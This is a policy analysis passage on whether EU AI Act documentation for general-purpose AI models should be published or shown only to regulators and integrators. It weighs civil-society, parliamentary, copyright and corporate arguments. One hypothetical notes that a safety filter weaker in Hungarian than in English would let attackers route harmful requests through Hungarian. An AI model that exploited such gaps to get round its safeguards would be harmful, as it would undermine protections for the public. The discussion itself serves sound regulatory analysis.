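# Public disclosure versus regulator-only access for general-purpose AI model documentation

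## Which documents exist and who may see them under EU law

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has required companies that supply these models to document how they trained them, what data and how much computing power they used, and what uses the models are for. Most of this documentation is not public. Companies provide it to a supervisor in Brussels, if requested, and to firms that build on the model. Whether companies should have to publish it is contested, and the answer depends partly on which document is being discussed.

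The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines defines the parties. A provider is the company that develops a model, or commissions one, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A firm that builds someone else's model into its own AI system is an integrator ("downstream provider" in the Act). Integrators often train a model further, but this rarely makes them providers. They become providers only if the further training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model, and even then they document only their own changes. The Commission's AI Office supervises providers.

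The Act classifies the most capable general-purpose models as models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models. Providers may contest the classification, and the Commission may apply it to models below 10^25 operations. Providers of models with systemic risk have all the obligations of other providers, and must also evaluate their models, assess and limit severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

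The Act states these duties briefly, and much of the working detail comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary text written by independent experts and dated July 2025. Providers may follow it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. The Act's duties apply to every provider, but the Code's templates, deadlines and exact wording apply only to signatories. Non-signatories must show the Commission by other adequate means that they comply.

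### Five documents and their audiences

| Document | Source of the duty | Who owes it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | AI Act, Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI | All providers, with an open-source exemption | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information for integrators | AI Act, Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII | All providers, with the same exemption | Integrators |
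| Training-content summary | AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | All providers | Everyone |
| Safety framework | Code of Practice, under Article 55 of the Act | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Model report | Code of Practice, under Article 55 of the Act | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | AI Office; the public may get a summary |

Article 53 also requires providers to adopt a copyright policy, but the debate about publication concerns the five documents in the table.

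Margoni and King (2026) read Article 53 as deliberately tiered, with sensitive information going to narrow audiences under confidentiality and information essential to public accountability being published. The only document that every provider must publish is a summary of the model's training content, completed on a template that the Commission issued on 24 July 2025, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. Under Recital 107 of the Act, which Margoni and King cite, this summary should help parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise and enforce their rights. It is therefore mainly an aid to rights holders and was never meant as a general account of how well or how safely a model works.

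Technical documentation describes what a model is and how its provider made it. The safety framework and the model report cover what the model might do and why its provider considers the risk acceptable. The Code's drafters created these two safety documents as a way to meet the AI Act's general safety duties, and the Act does not mention either by name.

The two kinds of document overlap somewhat. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, an online copy of the law's minimum list for technical documentation, has two sections. The first applies to all providers and covers topics such as architecture, training methods, data, computation and energy use. The second applies only to models with systemic risk and adds evaluation strategies and results, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and a detailed account of how the software components fit together. The Code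 covers this second section in its safety chapter. A proposal to publish "the technical documentation" could therefore mean publishing a few pages of specifications for a modest model or the test results of one of the most powerful models.

### How the Model Documentation Form works

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) provides a single template, the Model Documentation Form, for the information every provider must document. The Form combines the technical documentation with the information for integrators. Each row is an item, such as the model's release date or the energy used to train it, with a cross in the column of each audience it is intended for. There are columns for the AI Office, national authorities and integrators, but none for the public.

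A cross in the integrators' column means that the provider should supply the item proactively. A cross in either of the other two columns means that the provider must have the item ready but need not supply it until the AI Office requests it. Only the AI Office can make such a request, so a national authority that needs an item has to go through it. This is expected to happen when the authority is checking a high-risk AI system, such as recruitment software, whose maker built it on another company's model. Every request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only items strictly necessary for the task. Providers do not have to send the AI Office a completed Form when they release a model, and in principle the Office may never receive one. The Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, a year after the duty to document took effect, as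 Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Integrators can ask for more information than the Form gives them if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to meet their own duties under the Act. A signatory must supply it within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days after the request unless circumstances are exceptional. The provider may still protect its intellectual property and trade secrets.

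Signatories must have the information on file when they place the model on the market. They must update it when the model changes, and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model's market release. They need not use the Form, provided they record the same information.

The Form is short, with recommended lengths that total about 3,000 words. These include 20 words on the model's architecture, 400 on the training process and 300 on how the provider obtained and selected its data. The Form has no field for evaluation results, although Article 53(1)(a) includes them in the technical documentation. The safety chapter covers them for models with systemic risk, but for other models even the AI Office would have to ask for test scores separately.

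### One model on the Form

An invented model has 200 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. Its provider keeps those values secret and sells access to the model over the internet. The model was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), using 2,600 megawatt-hours of electricity. By a common approximation of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 2.9 × 10^24 operations. That is well above the general-purpose mark but below the systemic-risk threshold, so the provider owes no safety framework or model report.

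| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Integrators | Duty to tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 200 billion | 100 to 500 billion | 100 to 500 billion | None |
| Training computation | 2.9 × 10^24 operations | Order of magnitude: 10^24 | Nothing | None |
| Training energy | 2,600 MWh | 2,600 MWh | Nothing | None |
| Data provenance | Categories of source | Categories of source | Categories of source | Only through the training-content summary |
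| Intended uses | Description of about 200 words | Same description | Same description | None |

Both authority columns show what each body may obtain on request, not what it already holds.

The parameter count shows most clearly how the Form gives different readers different levels of precision. The AI Office may see the figure to at least two significant digits, while national authorities and integrators get a band so wide that a model of 450 billion parameters would look the same to them as this one. The Act contains no such bands. The minimum list for integrators in the European Commission's *Annex XII* includes the "number of parameters", and Annex XI requires the same in the documentation for authorities, with no coarser version for national ones. The band may be justified for integrators, because Article 53(1)(b) makes their entitlement subject to the protection of trade secrets, but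 the parallel provision on authorities has no such condition. Oliver and Bommasani's chapter also states that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so an integrator who wanted the exact number would have an argument for getting it.

Both sets of authorities may see the same figure for training energy, but integrators do not see it, even if they would like it for their own environmental reporting. The figure may be an estimate. A provider that lacks critical information from its computing or hardware supplier may enter "N/A" and explain what is missing. The Commission has not yet set a common measurement method, so the provider also describes its own. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission has consulted on a measurement framework and on a possible AI energy and emissions label. A label could give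 buyers some of this information without giving them access to the Form.

The provider ticks boxes on the Form to show where its data came from: web crawling, publicly available datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data, synthetic data or other sources. All three audiences see which boxes are ticked, but only authorities receive the fuller account of how the provider obtained and selected the data, including how it acquired the rights to third-party material. The Form takes its definitions of the categories from the template for the training-content summary. The public learns something about provenance from that summary, in as much detail as the template requires.

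The description of intended uses also goes to all three audiences. Providers have no duty to publish it, but that matters least for this entry because it is supposed to match what the provider already states in its instructions, terms and conditions, and sales material, much of which is on the company's website.

### What providers must publish and what authorities must keep confidential

Very little of the technical documentation has to be public. Measure 1.2 of the transparency chapter requires signatories to publish contact details, normally on their website, through which the AI Office and integrators can request access. The Act separately requires every provider, signatory or not, to publish a summary of its training content.

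For the remaining contents of the Form, Measure 1.2 replaces "will" with much weaker wording, under which signatories "are encouraged to consider" whether they can disclose the information to the public, in whole or in part, to promote public transparency. A signatory that considers disclosure and publishes nothing has done all that the measure calls for.

A signatory may publish its documentation, because the Act's confidentiality rule binds only those who obtain information from the provider. Under *Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act must respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, to protect trade secrets, source code and other intellectual property, as well as national security and the conduct of investigations. Authorities may request only data they strictly need, and they must store it securely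 and delete it once it has served its purpose. Over time, the company that made a model will therefore hold the fullest archive of the model's documentation.

Oliver and Bommasani apply the same duty of confidentiality to everyone who receives information from the Form, including integrators. A firm that builds on a model therefore cannot simply publish the confidential parts of what its supplier sent.

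Confidentiality under Article 78 does not cover the cases in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which protects certain disclosures, such as whistleblowing in the public interest. Margoni and King stress that the Act thereby makes secrecy subject to the directive's limits. Authorities can still circulate warnings and may share confidential material with regulators outside the EU under suitable agreements.

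### The safety documents and Measure 10.2

The AI Office does not have to request the safety documents. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) commits signatories to giving the Office unredacted access to their safety framework within five business days of approving it internally. The framework sets out how the company assesses severe risks in general: its risk levels, the safeguards each would require, who inside the company is responsible, and when it expects its models to reach a higher level.

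The model report applies this to a particular model and reveals far more than the Model Documentation Form. It must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to those risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, the safety and security measures in place, and the signatory's plans for developing the model over the next six months. The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, and signatories may redact only what national security laws require. They may submit the report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers that they are acting in good faith and they provide an interim report. Signatories must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months,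 with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

Public access to these documents depends on Measure 10.2, under which signatories will publish a summarised version of the framework and of each model report "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove from the summary sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine the effectiveness of safety or security measures. A published summary of a model report must at least describe, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the measures taken.

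The opening condition of Measure 10.2 makes publication depend on whether it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, not on any right of the public to know. The measure does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary. The signatory must make the initial decision, because it has to take some view before it publishes or declines to.

A signatory need not publish a summary of a model report if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model under criteria in the Code's appendix. If all its models meet those criteria, it need not publish a summary of its framework either. The signatory must justify its reliance on this concept in the model report, so the AI Office may be the only reader of its reasons for not publishing.

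### The open-source exemption and the 2026 amendments

Providers of some open-source models do not have to produce the technical documentation or the information for integrators. To qualify under Article 53(2), a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the parameters together with information on architecture and usage. The Commission adds that the provider must not charge for the model. Such providers still need a copyright policy and a training-content summary, and the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

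If the provider of the 200-billion-parameter model had released it on those terms, anyone could count its parameters exactly, whereas an integrator cannot learn the exact number for the closed version. But the exemption does not require the provider to publish the energy figure, and because the provider would have no duty to draw up technical documentation, it would not have to record the figure for the authorities either.

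The AI Omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744, amended the EU's AI Act but left its documentation rules unchanged. It was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) does not change Article 53, Article 78, Annex XI or Annex XII of the AI Act. The "Article 53" it does amend belongs to a regulation on aviation. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated version as at 27 July 2026, accordingly marks no passage as new or amended.

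The Omnibus changed the Code's legal status. The Commission may no longer approve a code of practice for general-purpose models by an implementing act; instead, it assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes its assessment. According to a recital, such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a provider complies with the Act. The Commission keeps its power under Article 53(6) to amend Annexes XI and XII as technology develops. This lets it change what the documentation contains, but Article 53 itself sets who may see it.

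## The case for publishing model documentation

On 3 July 2025, a week before the final Code of Practice came out, the Commission showed participants in the drafting the last changes, which included deleting provisions on public transparency. The next day, six organisations and four individuals wrote to the Commission and the Code's chairs, asking them to restore the earlier wording. The signatories included SaferAI, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, which all work on AI safety or policy. The European Writers' Council, a federation of authors' associations, also signed, and its notice *Code of Practice* (2025) contains the full letter.

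The letter is the most carefully argued case for publication, but its call for "public transparency" covers only the safety framework and the model report, which are required only for the most capable models. It does not mention the Model Documentation Form. MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025) also describes the letter as a plea about risk-management documentation.

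### The argument from proportionality

The coalition disputed the Commission's view that the AI Act gave no legal basis for the deleted provisions, and then argued that publication would be proportionate. Under EU law's proportionality test, a burden is justified only if it serves its aim, no lighter measure would serve that aim equally well, and its disadvantages do not clearly outweigh its benefits.

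On whether publication serves its aim, the letter starts from the nature of systemic risks: they are severe, they can threaten people's physical safety, and they fall on third parties who never agreed to them. If those people know what they are exposed to, the coalition argued, they can do something about it. Outsiders can spot flaws in a company's risk assessment early, develop countermeasures and build defences where they need them. The contents of a model report make this plausible. Suppose a report described a model as unusually good at breaking into old software, and set out plans to improve it over the next six months. A hospital's security team would then have good reason to bring its updates forward. (The company's competitors would find the same page interesting.)

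The second step of the argument is that no less restrictive measure would work. The coalition argues that only public transparency can inform citizens of risks that companies impose on them without their consent. This step is hard to dispute if the aim is to inform citizens, since a confidential report to the AI Office informs none of them. But a competent supervisor might be able to keep systemic risks low without publishing the documents, so the step is much easier to dispute if that is the aim. In its letter, the coalition treats both as aims of the law, and much of the disagreement about publication is over whether informing citizens is an aim in its own right.

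ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) strengthens the point about consent, although ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in drafting the Code, was not among the letter's first signers. Under the Code, providers set their own criteria for when a systemic risk is acceptable. ALLAI objects to commercial companies making this judgement at all, and wants them at least to show what public benefit justifies releasing a risky model. If companies decide how much risk other people bear, the people who bear it have a stronger claim to see the reasoning than if an elected body had decided.

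The last step in the argument is that publication would add little cost, because companies must already write the safety documents to show the AI Office that they comply, and publishing them requires no new information. The coalition called the benefit to citizens extremely high, since they would know the risk and could judge whether a company's safeguards match it. The coalition is right about the cost of preparing and sharing the documents, but its letter omits the risks that opponents of publication care about most, which are what a rival might learn from the documents and what an attacker might do with a description of the safeguards.

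As a fallback, the coalition proposed that companies release the documents to anyone who asked instead of publishing them by default. It described this as the most minimal version that would still inform those who want to know. This is a small concession, since the coalition acknowledges in its letter that the consequences for a company would be similar, because citizens may share their concerns publicly, and a single request from a journalist could have much the same effect as publication. A summary would be a more obvious compromise, but the letter does not discuss whether one would be enough.

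Measure 10.2 of the final Code does provide for published summaries, but only if they are necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says companies must publish the summaries, whereas artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* keeps closer to the text and says they should appear when needed to reduce risks. The coalition's argument also affects how often the condition is met. Anyone who accepts its first two steps, that publication helps society manage systemic risk and that nothing else does the same job, should conclude that summaries are nearly always necessary, while a signatory that rejects those steps can conclude that they hardly ever are.

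ALLAI welcomed the summaries but doubted that redacted or high-level versions would reveal much. It still saw a benefit in them, because a company that has to publish something will treat safety as a commitment to the public and not just as an internal compliance exercise. Even a thin summary might have some of that effect, though probably less than a full report that outsiders could check against the company's conduct.

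### The protest in Parliament

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) took up the complaint within days. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* on 9 July, the day before the Code came out, that a cross-party group had sent the Commission written questions. The group objected to the "last-minute removal" of important parts of the Code, including public transparency, and to weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, names the MEPs as Brando Benifei of Italy, Michael McNamara of Ireland, Axel Voss and Sergey Lagodinsky of Germany, and Kim Van Sparrentak of the Netherlands. Benifei had helped negotiate the AI Act for Parliament.

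Voss posted the group's letter on LinkedIn. In the passage Andrews quotes, the MEPs asked how the Commission could consider due process safeguarded when it had not consulted Parliament on such significant changes, while "most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft". The group also held that the Code narrowed the scope of the Act and created legal uncertainty. The procedural complaint adds political weight to the coalition's case but not much argument, since it would stand even if the deleted provisions had been bad ones.

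Two of the five, Benifei and McNamara, who chaired Parliament's working group on implementing the Act, soon endorsed the Code. In a statement on 16 July, summarised in MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025), they called the final text a "compromise that retains core protections". According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025), they thought it balanced industry's concerns against civil society's demands, including on transparency, despite heavy lobbying. They urged every provider to sign. Benifei had also told Andrews that providers had won important concessions and so had "no excuse not to uphold the Code".

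A legislator can object to a deletion and still prefer the resulting Code to none, especially three weeks before the duties take effect. But the episode suggests that these MEPs would have given up publication if they had to. After the Code was final, Benifei focused on whether the AI Office would enforce it. His earlier worries had also been about other documents. Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align* reports that in February 2025 he told a parliamentary committee of "serious concerns" about the transparency of training data and about integrators' access to it.

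### Why the Open Data Institute wants the Form published

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit that works on how organisations collect and share data, gave three rounds of feedback on the Code's transparency chapter. It wants future versions to require public technical documentation, which the present one only encourages signatories to consider. ODI wants this information to be available to researchers, journalists and civil society organisations, who study the social, ethical and environmental effects of AI systems but are not among the Form's audiences. It argues that many of the most important facts about a model concern its data, and that people need these facts to take part in decisions about how data is used. This argument applies equally to modest and powerful models because it does not depend on the model being dangerous.

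Publishing the Form as it stands would not satisfy ODI, which thinks the Form lets companies say very little. Several entries are open text boxes, including one for a general description of what the training and test data covers. The provider of the invented 200-billion-parameter model could write that it used "a broad mixture of web text, licensed material and computer code, filtered for quality", which would tell a reader almost nothing that is not also true of its competitors. ODI calls the result "transparency washing", the appearance of openness without any real change in accountability. It proposes specific criteria and predefined categories for the answers. Providers might have to give the share of text in each language, the dates of collection and the filters applied, which would make an uninformative answer easy to spot. ODI also proposes guidance to help small organisations document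 their models with fewer resources.

ODI also wants the entries in a machine-readable format, so that software can collect and compare them across models. It recommends documenting the underlying datasets in a shared standard such as Croissant, which it helps to maintain. It would also add details of the data supply chain: permanent identifiers for datasets, the names of the organisations that curated and labelled them, and an account of the human work involved. Its last proposal, which goes beyond the Form, is for providers to work with independent researchers to assess a model's likely effects before release and share the findings publicly. ODI's precedent is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which set up a process for vetting researchers who request data from online platforms.

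Some of these proposals would be worth adopting even if the Form were never published, because better questions and machine-readable answers would also help the AI Office, as ODI points out. The case for publication therefore depends on outsiders doing something with the answers that the Office would not. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, makes part of this case in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. It argues that more public information would promote independent evaluation of models, and that documentation is most useful when people can compare one model with another. It does not ask for a duty to publish, but it wants later versions of the Code to give more guidance on what companies should release, for both the technical documentation and the summaries of the safety documents.

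The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research and advocacy group that took part in drafting the Code, complained that the third draft required providers to disclose only their contact details and left all substantive disclosures about data, models, outcomes and governance optional. It proposed replacing "signatories are encouraged" with "signatories commit to" throughout. In Measure 1.2 of the final Code, this change would achieve less than CAIDP presumably wants, because signatories would commit only to consider disclosure.

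CAIDP had also objected that the third draft made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights optional, and ALLAI reports that the final Code no longer treats those risks as secondary. However, the drafters still only encouraged publication of the technical documentation.

### What authors want to know about training data

Authors, publishers and performers have the narrower aim of finding out whether a company trained its model on their work, so that they can demand payment, refuse permission or sue. Rights holders quoted in IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025) called it essential that the template for the training-content summary allow "effective exercise and enforcement of copyright". A coalition of authors, journalists, performers and publishers raised similar concerns about the Code and the template in a letter to the EU's member states,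 reproduced in CEPIC's *EU AI Act*. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) report in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, that civil society representatives, including rights holders, saw improvements in the final Code but remained dissatisfied.

In March 2026 the European Parliament took their side, by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions. Its resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), asks the Commission to act but is not binding. Voss, one of the five MEPs who had protested in July, was the rapporteur. The preamble calls for an itemised list of every copyright-protected work used in training, wherever the training took place. The duty would apply to firms that use AI systems as well as those that make models, and it would also cover works that a system looks up while answering a question. Parliament considers that merely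 identifying the third-party content a company used does not reveal a trade secret. It was more cautious about the records that companies would have to keep of their web crawling, and asked for a balance between transparency and trade secrets there.

The resolution suggests giving the information to a trusted intermediary, such as the EU Intellectual Property Office, but does not clearly ask for publication. The intermediary would notify rights holders whose works appear and check whether companies had disclosed everything. A novelist would learn that a company had trained a model on her book, and the rest of the list could stay private. This may work better than a public list for enforcing copyright, since few writers would search through millions of entries.

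Under Parliament's proposal, if a company failed to meet the transparency duties in full, courts would presume that it had used the protected works in question unless it proved otherwise. At present, a rights holder who sues has to show that the company used a work, even though the company holds the records of what it used. Parliament also described transparency as an essential prerequisite for a licensing market, which makes sense because rights holders can hardly negotiate a price for a use they cannot detect.

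The European Commission offered less in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), relying mainly on the existing training-content summary. This summary names the large public datasets that a provider used and the top 10 per cent of the internet domains that it scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a large provider scraped a million domains, its summary would name 100,000 of them, and a writer whose site was among the other 900,000 would not find it listed. The summary also does not show which works the provider took from a listed domain.

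To fill the gap, the Commission recommends that providers voluntarily answer rights holders who ask about works on particular domains. It promised to "explore the need for complementary mechanisms" and to look into strengthening rights holders' position in enforcement. In its reply, the Commission did not commit to an itemised list or mention the presumption.

### How far the demands overlap

Meeting one of these demands would do little to meet the others. The table compares what each would reveal about the hypothetical model, which is below the systemic-risk threshold, and about a model above it.

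| Demand | The 200-billion-parameter model | A model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 letter: publish the safety documents | Nothing, because its provider owes none | Risk assessment, test results and safeguards |
| ODI: publish an improved Form | Size, energy use, and fuller detail on data | The same, but no safety test results |
| European Parliament: itemise protected works | Which works it trained on, at least to their rights holders | The same |

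The reasons for publishing one type of documentation do not easily apply to another. People may have a right to know about a severe risk that they never accepted, but this does not show that they have a right to know how many parameters a harmless model has. A researcher comparing the energy use of fifty models does not need to know any developer's plans for the next six months. The case for disclosing training data is persuasive, but it supports confidential disclosure about as well as public disclosure.

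Advocates of publication sometimes confuse the different documents. The European Writers' Council introduced the July letter with the slogan that authors have a right to know what is in the black box, but the letter is a request for documents about severe risks and does not mention training data. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), by WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, contains a larger error. WITNESS had criticised the third draft for weakening disclosure, and it welcomed the final Code on the grounds that providers must now produce "detailed, publicly accessible documentation of model architecture, design choices" and training data. Of these, only the training-content summary has to be public, and ODI and CAIDP were still asking for the rest to be published.

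## The case for showing documentation only to authorities and integrators

Much of Google's and Microsoft's written case against wider disclosure appears in papers they wrote for governments. In early 2025, while experts were still drafting the Code, both companies sent position papers to German ministries. The papers are now public because Germany keeps a register of such lobbying.

Google addressed publication most directly, in the two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*. The Lobbyregister entry *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) shows that Google Germany sent it to the Federal Ministry of Finance on 17 February 2025. Commenting on the Code's second draft, Google called the public transparency requirements excessive and said they created security risks and went beyond the AI Act. It added that drafting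 and releasing reports every six months "keeps essential personnel away from core business". On the same day, it sent members of the Bundestag a one-page German paper, *AI Act Code of Practice*, which objects that the sprawling list of information to be published would conflict with intellectual property, trade secrets and cybersecurity.

Google's objections cover both kinds of document. Parameter counts, energy use and data licensing belong to the technical documentation, while the regular reports concern the safety of the most capable models. Its complaint about staff time is mainly about writing the reports, since a confidential report takes about as long to write as a public one. Publication adds redaction and legal review, which may take considerable work, but Google does not mention this. Microsoft made the same complaint without mentioning publication. It argued in *Key opportunities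 for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* that six-monthly assessments would divert safety engineers and researchers into "producing redundant documentation".

Microsoft went further in a paper on the third draft, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. The paper does not name its author, but the register entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to the economics ministry on 8 April 2025. Microsoft wanted to remove or loosen four items in the Model Documentation Form:

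- how a model's architecture departs from standard designs
- the exact number of data points used for training, testing and validation
- the methods and models used to generate synthetic data (training material that a model produces)
- the computation needed to run the finished model.

Microsoft argued that these items went beyond the Act or put trade secrets at risk, without clear value to regulators. It would have a provider describe, for example, how its design choices affect the model's behaviour instead of describing a new architecture. The Form is for authorities and integrators, so Microsoft was objecting even to the AI Office seeing this information.

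Four of the five main arguments for restricted access appear in these papers or in submissions from trade bodies and think tanks. The fifth, about candour, has no obvious corporate source.

### Legislators already chose the readers

Google wrote that the draft Code revived ideas that legislators had "debated and rejected", but did not identify them. It counted the disclosure of proprietary information among the draft's excesses. CCIA, a technology trade association, argued more generally in *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, on its Disruptive Competition Project blog, that the Code could succeed only if it was fully aligned with the Act. The Commission similarly considered that the deleted transparency provisions had no legal basis.

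The argument has some force. Parliament and the member states decided who would receive each document under Article 53, and they said so when they wanted something to be public, as with the training-content summary. A voluntary code written by unelected drafters seems a poor way to change those decisions.

This reasoning applies best to the technical documentation. The safety framework and the model report come from the Code, so legislators did not choose their readers in the same way. Whether the law permits a duty to publish them is a separate question. The reasoning is also not evidence that the legislators chose well, so someone could accept all of it and still want the Act amended.

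### Trade secrets lose their value once public

Trade secrets are the most common ground for restricting access. Google was worried about disclosing details of licensing agreements, how it acquires and processes data, and its methods for dealing with harmful content. Microsoft's paper on the second draft named departures from standard architecture and information about "each step or stage" of training. SIIA, an American software association representing nearly 400 companies, warned the AI Office that overly rigid transparency requirements might expose trade secrets or security vulnerabilities. It did support model cards, which are short public descriptions of a model.

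The best reason for caution is that publication cannot be reversed, whereas the EU can publish withheld documentation later. The law protects a trade secret only while it is secret. An official bound to confidentiality by Article 78 can read how a company filtered its data without destroying the value of the method. Once the method is on a website, every competitor can read it, including those outside Europe that owe the EU no documentation.

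How much a rival could learn from the documentation depends on the item. It would learn little from the energy figure for the invented 200-billion-parameter model. It might learn more from a good account of how the provider chose its training data, but the Form's short entry on that leaves little room for detail a rival could copy. The case for restricting access is stronger for the model report because it includes development plans.

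Google itself suggested reducing the risk by using "bands or categories" instead of precise counts. The final Form gives some readers the parameter count as a band, and the same approach could work for the public. Integrators, unlike the public, owe the provider confidentiality, but a band that any integrator may see, including one that competes with the provider, is probably not much of a secret. Agence Europe reported that the Business Software Alliance, which represents companies such as Microsoft and Adobe, welcomed the final Code's improved protection of trade secrets. Critics of publication had therefore won much of what they wanted on this point.

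### Details of safeguards could help attackers

Google and SIIA warn of security risks, and Microsoft's paper on the second draft refers to "information hazards", meaning true information that can cause harm if it spreads. None describes an attack in detail, but the test results and safeguards in a model report suggest how one might work.

Suppose a report recorded that a filter stopped 99 per cent of requests for help with nerve agents in English but only 80 per cent in Hungarian. The AI Office could use these figures to press the company to fix the filter, but an attacker who saw them would write in Hungarian. Publishing them before the repair would put members of the public at greater risk without helping them much, since they could do little to protect themselves.

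The example favours secrecy because only the company can make the repair. In other cases outsiders can act, like the hospital that brings its software updates forward. Publication helps both the hospital and the attacker, and who gains more depends on who can respond faster. A general warning might be enough for the hospital without helping an attacker much, and the redactions that Measure 10.2 allows make such a warning possible.

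Google applies the security argument much more widely, writing that detailed disclosure of parameter counts, training infrastructure and energy use "would create security vulnerabilities". This is plausible for infrastructure, since a description of a data centre might help someone planning to break in. It is harder to see how a parameter count would help an attacker, and Google does not explain. The papers also cite no case of an attacker using published documentation, but they do not establish whether such harm occurs.

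### Companies may tell a regulator more in private

No company appears to have made this argument in writing. It is absent from the Google and Microsoft papers discussed above, perhaps because a company making this argument would be admitting that it writes less frankly for the public. The argument is still worth considering because it is the only one of the five in which secrecy improves supervision.

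In a useful model report, engineers admit problems, such as a test they do not trust or a safeguard that worked in the laboratory but has never faced a determined attacker. If only the AI Office will read the report, the company has a reason to keep these admissions, because an official who understands the problem may accept a plan to fix it. If journalists, investors and claimants' lawyers will read it too, the company's lawyers will want to replace the admissions with phrases like "testing is ongoing", which would leave both the regulator and the public without the details.

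Publishing a separate summary avoids some of this, because the full report stays confidential. But employees who know that a summary will follow may still hesitate to write anything in the report that would make the summary look misleading. Signatories must give the AI Office their relevant test results in any case, so candour matters most for doubts and judgements that no rule can specify in advance.

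Microsoft's paper on the third draft suggests that a promise of confidentiality is not always enough to make a company forthcoming. Microsoft was unwilling to give the AI Office details of new architectures or synthetic data, even in confidence. It also wanted reporting of "near-misses", events that almost became serious incidents, to be voluntary, arguing that their scope was unclear and that the Act covers only confirmed incidents. Yet near-misses are the kind of information that a frank, private relationship with a regulator should bring out. Microsoft might still volunteer more than it wants the law to require.

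### General readers may be unable to use the documents

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, makes this argument most clearly. Its *Submission to the Multi-stakeholder Consultation ‘Future-Proof AI Act’* (2024) says that model cards help integrators, who can use a model's stated limitations to set limits on their own products. ITIF opposes requiring the same detail for the general public because, it argues, this would not promote accountability, informed decisions or trust, and could overwhelm readers with information they do not need. The Center for Data Innovation, an ITIF affiliate, also recommends different levels of disclosure across the value chain (Bhatti, *Comments to the European AI Office on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI Models*).

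Microsoft comes closest to this among the companies. In its paper on the second draft, it warns that some figures risk "misinterpretation" because there are no standard methods for tracking and reporting them. One example is the computation used to run a model. If one provider counts only the main calculation and another also counts failed requests and safety filters, the more careful company will look more wasteful. Microsoft does not say that the public in particular would misread the figures, and in the same passage it worries about confusing integrators. A common method of measurement would solve this problem for every reader.

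ITIF's objection is weaker when documentation is published for specialists. Some of the researchers and journalists the ODI wants to have the documentation would understand it better than many of the people now entitled to see it. A retailer that builds a customer-service chatbot on a general-purpose model receives the information as an integrator, but a professor who studies such models does not unless she builds a product with one. Most people never read company accounts either, but they can benefit when analysts do. The objection is still a good reason not to rely on publication alone, since people outside the industry cannot hold anyone to account with a document they cannot interpret.

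### What companies said in public

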